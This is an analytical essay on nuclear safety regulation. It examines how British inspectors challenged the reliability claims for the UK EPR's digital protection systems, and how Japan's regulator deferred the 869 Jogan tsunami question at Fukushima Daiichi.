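On the Cambrian line, Network Rail decided what its assessor would examine, and it left out the two documents that lacked the crucial requirement. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decide for themselves what to examine, and ONR can refuse permission to build or run a reactor. In 2009, inspectors from ONR's predecessor examined the control system of the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA were proposing for Britain. The designers had claimed, in effect, that its two computer platforms would fail together only once in a billion demands. The inspectors doubted that anyone could support this figure. EDF and AREVA eventually lowered their claims and added a third protection system with no computer in it.

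### The company's own reviewers

Condition 23 of a British nuclear site licence requires the holder to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing such cases. ONR regards the licence holder as the main user of the safety case as well as its owner. It therefore wants the people who operate and maintain the plant to help prepare the case, so that it reflects how they actually work.

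ONR reissued its safety case guide in June 2026, combining two earlier guides and making few changes of substance. The main addition is guidance that a company using AI to draft a safety case, assemble its arguments or carry out safety analysis should disclose where and how it did so and check that the results are fit for purpose.

The company has to review the safety case before ONR assesses it. ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), a guide to inspecting these arrangements, describes a typical sequence in which authors write the case and verifiers check it. Independent reviewers who took no part in producing the case then assess it, and finally a nuclear safety committee considers it. The independent reviewers' job is the closest to a rail ISA's, although they may work for the company.

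These reviewers have to consider the earlier checks as well as the case itself. If they find a serious mistake in a calculation, the company should correct it and then find out why the verifier missed it. Otherwise the verifier may miss a similar mistake in the next case, and the reviewers may not catch it.

ONR applies the idea of common cause failure to this process too. A tight deadline or a badly designed bonus scheme can weaken the author, the verifier and the reviewer all at once, even though they seem to be separate safeguards. Inspectors therefore read committee minutes and samples of the reviewers' reports. ONR treats a long list of serious findings from the reviewers as a sign that the company relies too heavily on its last checks, rather than as evidence that the reviewers are good at their job. A serious problem that ONR itself finds is more worrying still, because the case has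 by then passed every internal check.

A company may also approve each document separately without asking anyone whether the whole case fits together. ONR reminds its inspectors that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case went through a process that appeared robust and included independent assessment.

### How inspectors choose what to read

ONR publishes its expectations as Safety Assessment Principles, each with a code. For example, EDR.3 covers common cause failure, and ESS.18 covers the independence of safety systems from failures elsewhere. The principles guide inspectors but do not bind companies, which may use another approach if they can show that it achieves the required safety.

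Inspectors seldom read a whole case. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises them to review the main claims broadly, then focus on whatever is important, new or uncertain. It most strongly recommends the "deep thin slice", which is much like rail assessors' vertical slice. An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples but examine each one just as deeply. Three or four samples are usually enough on a site visit, and the inspector should normally choose them because the company might offer its best work.

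Dallas also wants inspectors to work out what a good case would contain before they read much of the company's. The worst shortcomings are often omissions, and a document contains no clue to something the company never thought of. An inspector who starts with the company's document may simply follow its reasoning.

An inspector may accept an engineer's spoken assurance without documents if, for instance, the point is not central to the case, or if it is purely factual and the engineer has the knowledge and authority to confirm it. The inspector then records the engineer's name. If the point is central, the company must produce evidence, even if it has to repeat the original work. An inspector following this rule could not have closed the Cambrian finding on the basis of the weaker document that the supplier sent.

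Sampling is better at exposing bad habits than single mistakes. If a company routinely fails to support its claims, almost any sample will show it, but one wrong number in an unread document will probably go unnoticed. Dallas also warns of gaps between specialists. For example, an electrical inspector and a software inspector can each assume the other has checked the connection between their subjects.

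### From a query to a design issue

Since 2007, ONR and the Environment Agency have jointly run Generic Design Assessment, which lets them assess a reactor before anyone has chosen a site or applied for a licence. Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, in *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, explain that the regulators give technical advice at this stage and do not use their legal powers. The advice still matters because few companies would buy a reactor that the regulator seemed likely to reject, and changes are cheapest while the design is on paper.

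For the UK EPR, the inspectors examined the designers' claims in the second step of the process, the arguments in the third and the evidence in the fourth. They worked in the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) Nuclear Directorate, which became ONR in April 2011 and kept the same role.

An inspector who doesn't understand something, or wants more detail, sends the designers a technical query. Most concerns begin as queries, and many go no further. More serious ones become regulatory observations. Inspectors raise a regulatory issue when they have a significant safety concern that could prevent a successful outcome if the designers don't resolve it. They raised many queries about the UK EPR's control system but only one regulatory issue.

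The regulator sorts any issues that remain at the end of the fourth step into two groups. A "GDA issue" is a design issue that the designers must resolve before the regulator will agree to any construction that matters for nuclear safety. An "assessment finding" passes to the company that eventually builds the reactor, usually because the evidence depends on detailed design that nobody has done yet. The choice of group therefore determines whether the builder can start that construction before the issue is resolved.

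### Two kinds of evidence for software

British inspectors expect the safety case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the developers followed a sound process, with clear specifications, recognised standards and thorough testing of their own. The second, independent confidence building, is a separate examination of the finished product.

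The second part combines several checks because each finds different mistakes. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, one of the design issues for the UK EPR, lists three. Statistical testing runs the system through a large number of simulated plant events. Static analysis examines the code without running it, and can find errors in situations that the tests never produce. Compiler validation checks the tool that translates source code into instructions for the computer, since a faulty compiler can introduce an error into a correct program. The earlier assessment of Sizewell B included a direct comparison of the source code with the translated instructions. All these checks have to use the final version of the software.

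### The one-in-a-billion claim

The UK EPR's control system copied the one designed for Flamanville 3, a reactor in France. It used two computer platforms, each a family of hardware and software for building several different systems. Teleperm XS ran the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. SPPA-T2000, a Siemens product, ran much of the ordinary plant control and provided a second means of protection.

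The designers needed a reliability figure for each platform for their probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of individual failures. They used a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵ for the shared processing parts of Teleperm XS and 10⁻⁴ for those of SPPA-T2000. HSE's inspectors pointed out in the *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2009) that this amounted to claiming a pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the two together.

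The inspectors objected first to the individual figures. The normal limit for a claim about one computer-based safety system was 10⁻⁴, so the claim for Teleperm XS was ten times too ambitious. Guidelines from the French regulator's advisory group contained the same limit, so French practice did not support the claim either. The claim for SPPA-T2000 was exactly at the limit, but as far as the inspectors knew, nobody had developed that platform to the nuclear standards for protection systems. They expected both figures to be very difficult, if not impossible, to justify.

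The limit is roughly the lowest probability of failure that the evidence can support. Some computers may fail much less often than once in 10,000 demands, but this would be hard to show. By the calculation for the level crossing, supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence would take about 460,000 failure-free tests, and few projects could run that many.

EDF and AREVA tested less demanding reliability figures for the computers in their analysis and found that they probably had no margin to use them. With these more credible figures, the estimated risk from the reactor rose close to or above the regulator's Basic Safety Levels, benchmarks that a new plant should at least meet. The analysis therefore showed the reactor to be safe enough only if both platforms were about as reliable as the designers had assumed.

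Sizewell B was the obvious comparison. According to HSE, its designers claimed 10⁻⁴ for the computerised protection system alone and, for the most frequent faults, 10⁻⁷ for that system and the hardwired one together. (Salako and Zhao give a less demanding target for the computerised system but the same combined figure.) EDF and AREVA were therefore claiming a hundred times more reliability from two computer platforms than Sizewell B's designers had claimed from a computerised system and a hardwired one.

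A target of about 10⁻⁷ follows from how British inspectors treat rare events. Jones and colleagues report that designers normally have to provide for any sequence of faults likely to occur more often than once in ten million years. If a fault requiring a shutdown happened once a year, a reactor with one protection system and a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would fail to shut down about once in 10,000 years, a thousand times too often. A second system would have to catch all but one in a thousand of the faults the first one missed.

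### What independence would have required

The figure of 10⁻⁹ also depended on independence. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The designers' figures multiply to 10⁻⁹ only if SPPA-T2000's probability of failure on demand is still its ordinary 10⁻⁴ when Teleperm XS has already failed. SPPA-T2000 would have to handle 9,999 of every 10,000 demands that Teleperm XS had just failed to handle.

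Suppose instead that SPPA-T2000 failed on 1% of the demands that Teleperm XS missed. The joint probability of failure would be 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse than the claim, yet SPPA-T2000's own test record could look exactly the same. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody could measure the real figure. If Teleperm XS were as good as its designers claimed, engineers would need a billion demands to see it fail 10,000 times.

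The platforms may not have been so independent, because the same company had originally developed both and the systems built on them exchanged a great deal of data. The inspectors called the overall design too complex. They also noted that each platform ran several systems, so a shared fault in one platform could remove more than one layer of the reactor's defences.

The direction of data flow was a particular concern. Nuclear engineers grade control systems by their importance to safety, and Class 1 systems must meet the strictest standards. British practice let a Class 1 system send data to lower-class systems over a network but not receive data from them. In the UK EPR, lower-class systems appeared able to send data to the protection system, including permissives, which are signals that allow a function to operate. A fault in a system built to less strict standards might then interfere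 with an emergency shutdown, however carefully the engineers had built the protection system.

In the UK EPR design, neither the main control room nor the backup room for shutting down the reactor had any Class 1 displays or manual controls. An operator's order to shut the reactor down appeared to pass through a Class 3 system. Sizewell B and the AP1000, an American design also under assessment in Britain, had a hardwired shutdown control.

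### The regulatory issue of April 2009

The inspectors raised these concerns as a regulatory issue in a letter of 16 April 2009. They listed the Safety Assessment Principles that the designers, EDF and AREVA, had not shown they met, including those on common cause failure and on avoiding connections between systems. They asked the designers to reduce their claims for the two platforms and to justify the remaining figures, separately and in combination. The designers also had to determine whether a hardware backup was reasonably practicable.

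The inspectors suggested that a backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland, might be a way forward. A rail assessor could not have suggested this, because the ban on proposing solutions covers advice about a specific hazard. Dallas encourages nuclear inspectors to give constructive guidance, as long as they don't prescribe the answer and the company owns the solution. This probably saves time, but the inspectors may later have to assess an idea that was partly theirs.

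The regulator hired a technical support contractor to examine the design in more detail. Such contractors may advise inspectors but cannot make regulatory decisions. The contractor first used standards and guidance to list the features that any reactor's control system should have, and then compared the UK EPR with that list. It concluded that EDF and AREVA had not shown that the design followed many of the relevant principles. A separate review of how different the two protection platforms were reached a similar conclusion.

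The assessment was harder because the designers' safety report rarely cited the evidence for its claims. A revised version in June 2009 added references, but often only as a list for a whole section, so a reader couldn't tell which document supported which statement. Without knowing that, an inspector can't follow a thin slice down to the evidence.

### What the designers changed

EDF and AREVA agreed to change the design within months. The protection system would send data to lower-class systems but receive none from them over the network, and any exception would be justified separately. Operators would get Class 1 displays and manual controls. The designers lowered the claims for both computer platforms and added a non-computerised backup in case both were lost.

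The backup would have equipment in four separate divisions and would act when any two divisions detected a problem. Operators would also have manual controls wired directly to the plant's electrical switchgear, but the safety case would not rely on operators to act in the first 30 minutes.

| | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
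| Non-computerised backup | none | 10⁻³ |
| All systems, if fully independent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| All systems, if any fault that defeats Teleperm XS also defeats SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The last two rows are arithmetic on the claims and do not come from the designers' analysis. If every system is independent, the new figures multiply to the same one in a billion as the old ones. But in the original design, a fault common to both platforms left the reactor with 10⁻⁵ at best, a figure the inspectors did not believe. In the revised design, the backup still works after such a fault, which gives the 10⁻⁷ claimed for Sizewell B.

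The revised claims are also easier to support. At 99% confidence, supporting a pfd of 10⁻² takes about 460 failure-free tests, and 10⁻³ takes about 4,600. The designers still had to show that the backup was different enough from the computers, because a fault that made all three systems fail would make the last row wrong too.

### Whether the backup was worth adding

British law requires a nuclear company to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, it must adopt a safety measure unless the cost and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Somebody therefore had to judge how much risk the backup would remove.

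The backup's value depends almost entirely on how independent the two platforms are. With one demand a year and the designers' original figures, fully independent platforms would both fail about once in a billion years, and a backup that works 999 times out of 1,000 would prevent almost nothing. If the platforms always failed together, they would do so about once in 100,000 years, and the backup would prevent 10,000 times as many failures. No test could show which assumption was closer to the truth, so a designer who believed the original analysis could reasonably have called the backup a waste of money.

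There are other arguments against requiring the backup. The limit of 10⁻⁴ is a convention about how much reliability the evidence can support, and Teleperm XS may well have been more reliable than that. EDF and AREVA had followed a French design code that they described as largely based on international nuclear standards. A backup also needs maintenance, can activate when it isn't needed, and adds equipment to a design that the inspectors had already called too complex.

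Supporters of digital systems can also cite operating experience, but the records are too small to settle a claim of this size. An article carried by World Construction Network cites the British regulatory issue alongside a 2008 study of how digital protection systems had performed in service and risk models of four American power stations. Such records are useful, especially for finding faults that nobody predicted. But if 100 reactors each made one demand a year for 20 years without a failure, the 2,000 demands would show with 99% confidence only that the pfd was below about 1 in 430. The record would be weaker evidence if the reactors used different software.

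The inspectors relied mainly on precedent. Olkiluoto 3, the AP1000 and Sizewell B all had a hardware backup, so including one was clearly practicable. Jones and colleagues explain that this kind of judgement is more qualitative than quantitative, and that relevant good practice counts in law as an example of an acceptable balance between cost and risk. Precedent shows that other designers could afford to build a backup, but not how much safer it made their reactors.

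Other countries' versions of the EPR differed in their backups and displays. The Finnish reactor had a hardware backup, and both the Finnish and American designs had a Class 1 display. Flamanville 3 had no Class 1 display, and its control design, as submitted to Britain, had no hardware backup. The American nuclear regulator had completed a safety evaluation of Teleperm XS by 2009. The British inspectors planned to take this evaluation into account in the fourth step, but approving the platform would not have resolved their concerns about how the UK EPR's systems were connected.

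Operating the reactor will not settle the matter either. If the two platforms always failed together, at a rate of once in 100,000 demands, a reactor with one demand a year would still have a 99.94% chance of running for 60 years without needing the backup. Its owners could then wrongly conclude that the backup had been unnecessary.

I think the inspectors had the better argument, because the cost of the backup was known and the independence of the platforms was not.

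### Acceptance in December 2012

By November 2011, the lower claims and design changes had addressed the regulatory issue, according to ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011). The designers, EDF and AREVA, still had to supply much of the evidence, and ONR turned the most important gaps into design issues. The companies had to justify the new reliability figures, show that the backup was different enough from the computers, and make it easier to trace claims to their evidence.

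Another issue was that the submitted version of SPPA-T2000 used an obsolete generation of Siemens equipment, and the designers had to revise the safety case for a newer one.

The number of statistical tests remained in dispute. EDF and AREVA had proposed 5,000 tests on the real Teleperm XS equipment, with a possible 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. ONR still expected 50,000. By the earlier calculation, 50,000 failure-free tests give just over 99% confidence in the revised claim of a pfd of 10⁻⁴, while 5,000 give only about 39%.

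The designers' reluctance is understandable. If each test took ten minutes, 5,000 tests would take about five weeks and 50,000 nearly a year. ONR asked the designers to work out how many tests were reasonably practicable and to plan early, so that testing would not delay the start of operation. The final plan was for 50,000 tests, 48,000 of them statistical.

ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes how the designers resolved the remaining issues. Among other changes, they proposed using different types of equipment to process sensor signals and to pass commands to pumps and valves. If every protection system received its signals through the same type of module, a design fault in that module could give them all false readings, including the one that contained no computer.

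ONR issued its Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR on 13 December 2012. It had examined a sample of the case, and some evidence did not exist yet because the designers had not finished the detailed design. ONR was "broadly satisfied" with the control system and recorded the missing evidence as assessment findings for a future operator.

### The findings passed to Hinkley Point C

The first British site for the UK EPR was Hinkley Point C in Somerset, where NNB GenCo planned to build two reactors. In March 2014, ONR rated the control and instrumentation part of the company's 2012 safety report "below standard" in *NNB GenCo Ltd* (2014). The information was incomplete, several safety systems were still in development, and the company had copied much of the general material from a March 2011 version that the designers had since replaced.

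This was less alarming than it sounds, because NNB GenCo already intended to submit a major revision before asking for permission to build the nuclear part of the station, and ONR had not expected the 2012 report to support that decision alone. But it shows how easily a later safety case can lose improvements made in an earlier review. The 2012 report still largely used Flamanville 3's method of grading safety systems, although the designers had agreed a different one with ONR.

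In 2022, ONR released a list of findings for the future licensee, each with a deadline tied to a stage of the project. Many of the findings about the control system were due before the Teleperm XS cabinets could be shipped to the site. The licensee had to resolve a concern that the French regulator had raised about test records from SPPA-T2000's original development. If the independent assessor's role during the development of Teleperm XS had departed from the nuclear standards, the licensee also had to justify the departure and make up for it where necessary.

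One finding about diversity required the licensee to replace some built-in software in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in SPPA-T2000, and to avoid two other SPPA-T2000 components. The list does not give a reason, but most likely the two platforms had parts in common. A reviewer who looked only at the platforms' names and main functions would not have found this.

ONR's current guide warns inspectors about companies that put off readily solvable problems by leaving them in an action plan with no firm dates. The Hinkley Point C findings at least have deadlines, but the 2022 list doesn't show which ones the company had closed, so an outsider can't tell from it how much of the missing evidence now exists.

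The deadline for the 50,000 tests was "power raise", when operators start to increase the reactor's output. By then the company will have built the reactor and loaded its fuel. If the tests find a fault, the engineers will have to correct the software and decide how many tests to run again while the finished power station stands idle.

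## The Japanese nuclear regulator and the Fukushima tsunami hazard

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) faced an open question about reactors that had been running for decades, unlike Hinkley Point C, which isn't running yet. In June 2009, a geologist asked at one of NISA's expert meetings why the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had left out a great tsunami that struck the region in 869. NISA accepted TEPCO's interim report the next month and put the question off. It was still open on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant and the reactors lost their cooling. In his foreword to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, called the accident the worst at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl in 1986.

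Most of what follows comes from the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the Japanese government set up after the accident. The committee interviewed 772 people, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012).

### A review with no deadline

In September 2006, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body that double-checked NISA's work, revised its guideline on earthquake-resistant design. The next day, NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against the new guideline, an exercise known as the seismic back-check.

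Under a British nuclear licence, a company needs a safety case to operate, so a serious doubt about a hazard is also a doubt about whether it still has one. The Japanese back-check was much narrower and compared a plant with a single guideline. According to the Investigation Committee's interim report (2011), such guidelines were not formally regulatory requirements. Operators drew up their own plans for the work, and the reactors kept running in the meantime.

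The guideline was the first to require designers always to consider tsunamis, but it did so in a single clause. A plant had to withstand any tsunami that it was "appropriate" to assume might occur during its lifetime, even if only "extremely rarely". Nobody defined "extremely rarely". For earthquake faults, the guideline covered activity going back 120,000 years or more, and several people involved assumed that tsunamis would be treated the same way. But the usual method of calculating tsunami heights relied on written records going back only a few hundred years. The drafting panel included several seismologists but no tsunami specialist, and it never discussed the difference between the two time spans.

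NISA's back-check rules for calculating tsunami heights closely followed a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in February 2002. The electricity industry had started this work on its own initiative. Academics sat on the society's committee alongside utility staff, and TEPCO helped run its secretariat. An engineer using the method picks past tsunamis with reliable height records, models the earthquake behind each one, varies the model within reasonable limits and takes the worst result for the site. The calculated heights averaged about twice the recorded ones. But the method excluded any tsunami too old to have left reliable records, and the society did not mention this limit when it published the method.

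In 2000, the committee's chairman, Nobuo Shuto, asked whether the method should guarantee that important equipment would not flood, or whether the committee should accept that a bigger wave might come and plan for that too. The secretariat chose the guarantee. It explained that a nuclear plant must never release radioactivity, which made it hard to adopt an approach that allowed for a bigger wave.

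### From 3 metres to 15.7

TEPCO's original permits were based on a highest sea level of 3.1 metres, which the 1960 Chilean tsunami had reached at the port of Onahama. The company levelled the seaward edge of the site at 4 metres and put the emergency seawater pumps there. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the plant needed these pumps to transfer that heat to the sea.

In July 2002, a few months after the engineers' society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term forecast. It covered "tsunami earthquakes", which cause a much larger tsunami than their shaking would suggest. Three had struck along the Japan Trench in the previous 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The Headquarters concluded that another could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including off Fukushima, where nobody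 had recorded one.

The back-check forced TEPCO to decide what to do about this forecast. An expert it consulted in early 2008 advised it to take such an earthquake into account. By early June, its engineers had taken the society's model of an earthquake off Sanriku, further north, and moved it to the worst position for Fukushima Daiichi. They calculated wave heights of 9.3 metres near unit 2, 10.2 metres near unit 5 and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

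The engineers presented these figures to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, who managed the department responsible for nuclear facilities. A seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. At the end of July 2008, Muto decided to ask the engineers' society to study the forecast, to continue the back-check using the 2002 method, and to build defences later if the society's answer required them.

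Muto and Yoshida told investigators that they did not believe such a wave would come, and that they asked the society only as a precaution. They were also busy with another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which a 2007 earthquake had shaken much harder than its designers had assumed. Another worry was that a seawall might protect the plant but increase the harm to nearby villages.

TEPCO later defended the decision by describing the 2008 figures as trial calculations based on hypothetical assumptions, since nobody had yet settled on a model for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. That description is true, but it is a weak defence because TEPCO had itself adopted a hypothetical magnitude 7.9 earthquake for ground shaking, by supposing that three real earthquakes of 1938 had struck together. TEPCO also says it made its request to the society in June 2009, almost a year after Muto's decision.

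Another expert gave TEPCO better advice in December 2008. He said the company could build defences or ignore the forecast, but it would need positive evidence to ignore it. He suggested looking along the Fukushima coast for sand left by old tsunamis.

### The sand from 869

A court chronicle describes how the Jogan earthquake and a flood devastated the area around present-day Sendai in 869. In 1990, researchers working for Tohoku Electric, the neighbouring power company, published a study of sand that the tsunami had left on the Sendai plain. Yukinobu Okamura's group at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology took up the work in the 2000s.

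*Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami and lessons from the 2011 Tohoku* (Okamura, 2012) describes the group's method. The researchers took cores from rice fields to map the sand and dated plant remains just above and below it. They then simulated a series of possible earthquakes and compared the area each would have flooded with the mapped sand. The best match was an earthquake of magnitude 8.4 or more, with a 7-metre slip along a fault 200 kilometres long and 100 wide, off Miyagi and Fukushima. The sand also showed that large tsunamis had come roughly every 500 years.

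In October 2008, the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper with an early version of this model. TEPCO used it to calculate a wave height of up to 9.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi.

| TEPCO's calculation | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi | When NISA received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | The society's method | 5.4 to 5.7 m | 2002 |
| Mid-2008 | The 2002 forecast | Up to 15.7 m | 7 March 2011 |
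| Late 2008 | The 869 tsunami | 8.6 to 9.2 m | September 2009 |
| February 2009 | The society's method, with new seabed data | 5.4 to 6.1 m | August 2009 |

### What Okamura asked in 2009

NISA's experts had been reviewing TEPCO's interim back-check report since April 2008. According to a press report quoted in Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011), they had met 22 times by June 2009, and none of the seven panel members assigned to Fukushima Daiichi was a tsunami expert. Okamura plainly was one, so he was probably not among the seven.

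At the June meeting, Okamura told the panel, "I would like to ask why you have not touched on this at all" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Another press report, which alleyesonabama (2011) reposted, describes the exchange from a transcript. A TEPCO official answered that the company had used a much more recent magnitude 7.9 earthquake. Okamura pointed out that the 869 earthquake had knocked down a castle. The official replied that it was "a historic earthquake", and Okamura said he could not see how that led to TEPCO's conclusion. A NISA official ended the discussion by promising to follow up. The panel approved the report at its next meeting.

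NISA's approval of TEPCO's interim report was limited to ground shaking, because the company had left tsunamis for its final report. In July 2009, NISA accepted the earthquake motions that TEPCO had chosen for its design calculations, and the Nuclear Safety Commission agreed in November. NISA's evaluation also mentioned the 869 tsunami. TEPCO (2011) quotes the wording as "Appropriate responses based on the result and achievement of investigation", which includes no date, wave height or temporary precaution.

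Splitting a large review into stages is reasonable. A panel can judge the shaking calculations before the tsunami calculations are ready, just as British regulators passed unfinished matters on the UK EPR, which nobody had yet built, to the future operator. But the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were already running, so postponing the tsunami question left them exposed to the hazard.

### Asked but not pressed

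In August 2009, a NISA examiner followed up by asking TEPCO how it was dealing with the 869 tsunami. Yoshida told his staff not to mention the new wave heights unless NISA explicitly asked for them. On 28 August, they presented a height of 5 to 6 metres, calculated by the 2002 method. The examiner asked for the result for the 869 tsunami, and on 7 September TEPCO told NISA it was 8.6 to 8.9 metres.

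The examiner understood that a wave of 8 metres would put the pump motors under water and the reactors would lose their cooling. His section heads at NISA, however, saw no sign that such a tsunami was imminent. At this meeting, they encouraged TEPCO to finish its report, but made no written demand that TEPCO would have to answer, required no building work and did not tell their superiors. TEPCO took this as agreement to its plan. The assessor on the Cambrian line, by contrast, did record a finding, but closed it too easily.

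Yoshinori Moriyama, a senior NISA official, had been at the meeting where Okamura spoke. In March 2010 he heard that a rough calculation put the height of the 869 tsunami above the level of the site, and that the plant would probably need a seawall. He did not ask how high the wave was. In 2009 he had set up a forum for experts to discuss new findings of this kind, but he did not raise this one there. He later told investigators that he had not been sensitive enough to the information.

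TEPCO spent that winter looking for sand left by past tsunamis, as its adviser had suggested. It found traces of the 869 tsunami 10 kilometres north of the plant and none to the south. In May 2010 NISA correctly told the company that a lack of sand did not prove that no tsunami had reached the area, but again it asked for no action. According to Okamura, the water in 2011 reached one or two kilometres further inland than the sand it left.

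NISA arranged another meeting after learning that the earthquake Headquarters would soon publish a revised forecast covering the 869 earthquake. TEPCO presented the 15.7-metre figure at that meeting on 7 March 2011, almost three years after calculating it and four days before the tsunami struck. The society's answer was due in October 2012, and TEPCO said it could not complete any defences by then. NISA's officials warned that they might issue instructions once the revised forecast came out.

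### Capture, disagreement or a missing rule

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012). The commission concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*). It blamed the organisations and the regulatory system more than the competence of any individual.

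NISA's relationship with the nuclear industry was close to what economists call regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. NISA was part of the ministry responsible for energy supply, and it judged tsunami safety by a method that the industry had started and TEPCO had helped to write. On 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked the officials revising the earthquake forecast to make clear that nobody had identified the source of the 869 earthquake, and to reword passages that suggested such earthquakes happened repeatedly. The officials agreed to consider clearer wording without altering the facts. They rewrote the whole text after the disaster, so nobody knows how much they would have changed at TEPCO's request.

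Capture is only part of the explanation. The NISA examiner asked for the figures that Yoshida had told his staff to hold back, and NISA did not accept the sand survey as proof that the site was safe. These officials understood the danger but did not use what authority they had.

Another explanation is that scientists disagreed about the hazard. The committee interviewed several seismologists for *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents and Expansion*, a chapter of its final report, and found that before 2011 hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench. Scientists were split on whether tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench or only where past ones had been recorded. The Central Disaster Management Council, which chooses the earthquakes that local authorities must plan for, omitted both the 2002 forecast for the area off Fukushima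 and the 869 earthquake from its 2006 report. Its choices created legal duties, so its staff wanted a reliable model before including an earthquake.

That standard is sensible for a town deciding where to send people in an evacuation, but too weak for a nuclear plant, which has to be designed for very rare events. The disagreement was also about how likely the wave was. Using the society's research, TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami higher than the plant's design level at around 1 in 10,000 a year, and considered the risk low. By the British benchmark of once in ten million years, tsunamis this likely would have needed attention unless the plant could survive at least 999 in 1,000 of them.

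Capture and disagreement only partly explain why the question stayed open for so long. There was also no rule about what to do until it was settled. TEPCO was waiting for the society, and NISA was waiting for TEPCO's final report and the revised forecast. TEPCO then decided that the realistic course was to finish any building work before submitting the final report, so the defences would already be built by the time NISA received the report that would have prompted it to examine them.

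Anyone could have estimated the risk of waiting. If tsunamis like the one in 869 came every 450 to 800 years, as Okamura's group reported in 2010, the chance of one in the four years between Muto's decision and the society's answer was between about 0.5% and 0.9%. On TEPCO's figure of 1 in 10,000 a year, it was 0.04%. A regulator could have debated which figure to use, and then which precautions that risk justified over the four years. The records of the 2009 meetings show no such discussion.

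Regulatory capture probably helps explain why nobody wrote such a rule, since any rule would have cost the operators money. But a fully independent regulator could have made the same mistake if it had let the reactors run without conditions until the scientists agreed.

### How much anyone could have known

The evidence about 869 was incomplete when Okamura spoke. Satake's 2008 paper matched the sand on the Sendai and Ishinomaki plains, but called for surveys further north and south to establish the length of the fault. Okamura's group did not submit its results to the earthquake Headquarters until the spring of 2010, and the official evaluation was due in April 2011. Okamura defends the slow pace because he thinks people would have ignored a prediction of a larger tsunami without clear evidence.

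The 2011 earthquake was also bigger than the one in his model. Some scientists now think it combined two kinds of event, one like the 869 earthquake and one like the 1896 tsunami earthquake. Researchers had not imagined that the two could happen together, so NISA cannot fairly be blamed for failing to predict this.

In 2009, NISA had to decide whether TEPCO's safety argument still held after the company calculated a wave of at least 8.6 metres, which was easier than predicting an earthquake. TEPCO was protecting its pumps against 6.1 metres, so the argument could hold only if further research lowered the estimate by almost 30%. That was possible because the southern end of the fault was uncertain. But Okamura's model was deliberately a minimum, and the gaps in the evidence were at least as likely to raise the estimate.

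Hindsight also misleads about the seawall. If TEPCO had started building it in July 2008, it would have finished around the middle of 2012, more than a year after the tsunami. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) titled their paper *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, but prevention would have required something quicker than a wall. TEPCO's engineers considered waterproof pump motors and a building to enclose the pumps, and found technical problems with both. NISA could also have pressed for a temporary shutdown, since a reactor needs much less cooling months after it stops.

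In 2007, Ibaraki prefecture published a new tsunami map, and the owner of the Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima Daiichi, recalculated that a tsunami could reach 5.7 metres there. Although the forecast might have been wrong, the company decided to raise the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres at the plant. Water got in through openings the company had not finished sealing and stopped one emergency generator, but the unfinished work was enough to keep the other two running, and they powered the reactor's cooling.

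The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake, survived partly by luck. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, knew about the 869 tsunami when it chose a site level of 14.8 metres in about 1970, but it chose that height partly because it suited the earthworks. The 2011 wave reached about 13 metres, and the ground had sunk by a metre, leaving less than a metre to spare.

Few Japanese plants had finished the tsunami part of the back-check by 2011, so NISA's patience with TEPCO was fairly ordinary. Without the earthquake, hardly anyone outside the industry would have heard of it.

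### A new regulator

The government's committee asked for a new regulator separate from the industry ministry. Its requirements for the body included independence, authority, resources and expert staff, according to a summary of its interim report in NewEnergyNews' *THE CAUSES OF FUKUSHIMA* (2012). The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012.

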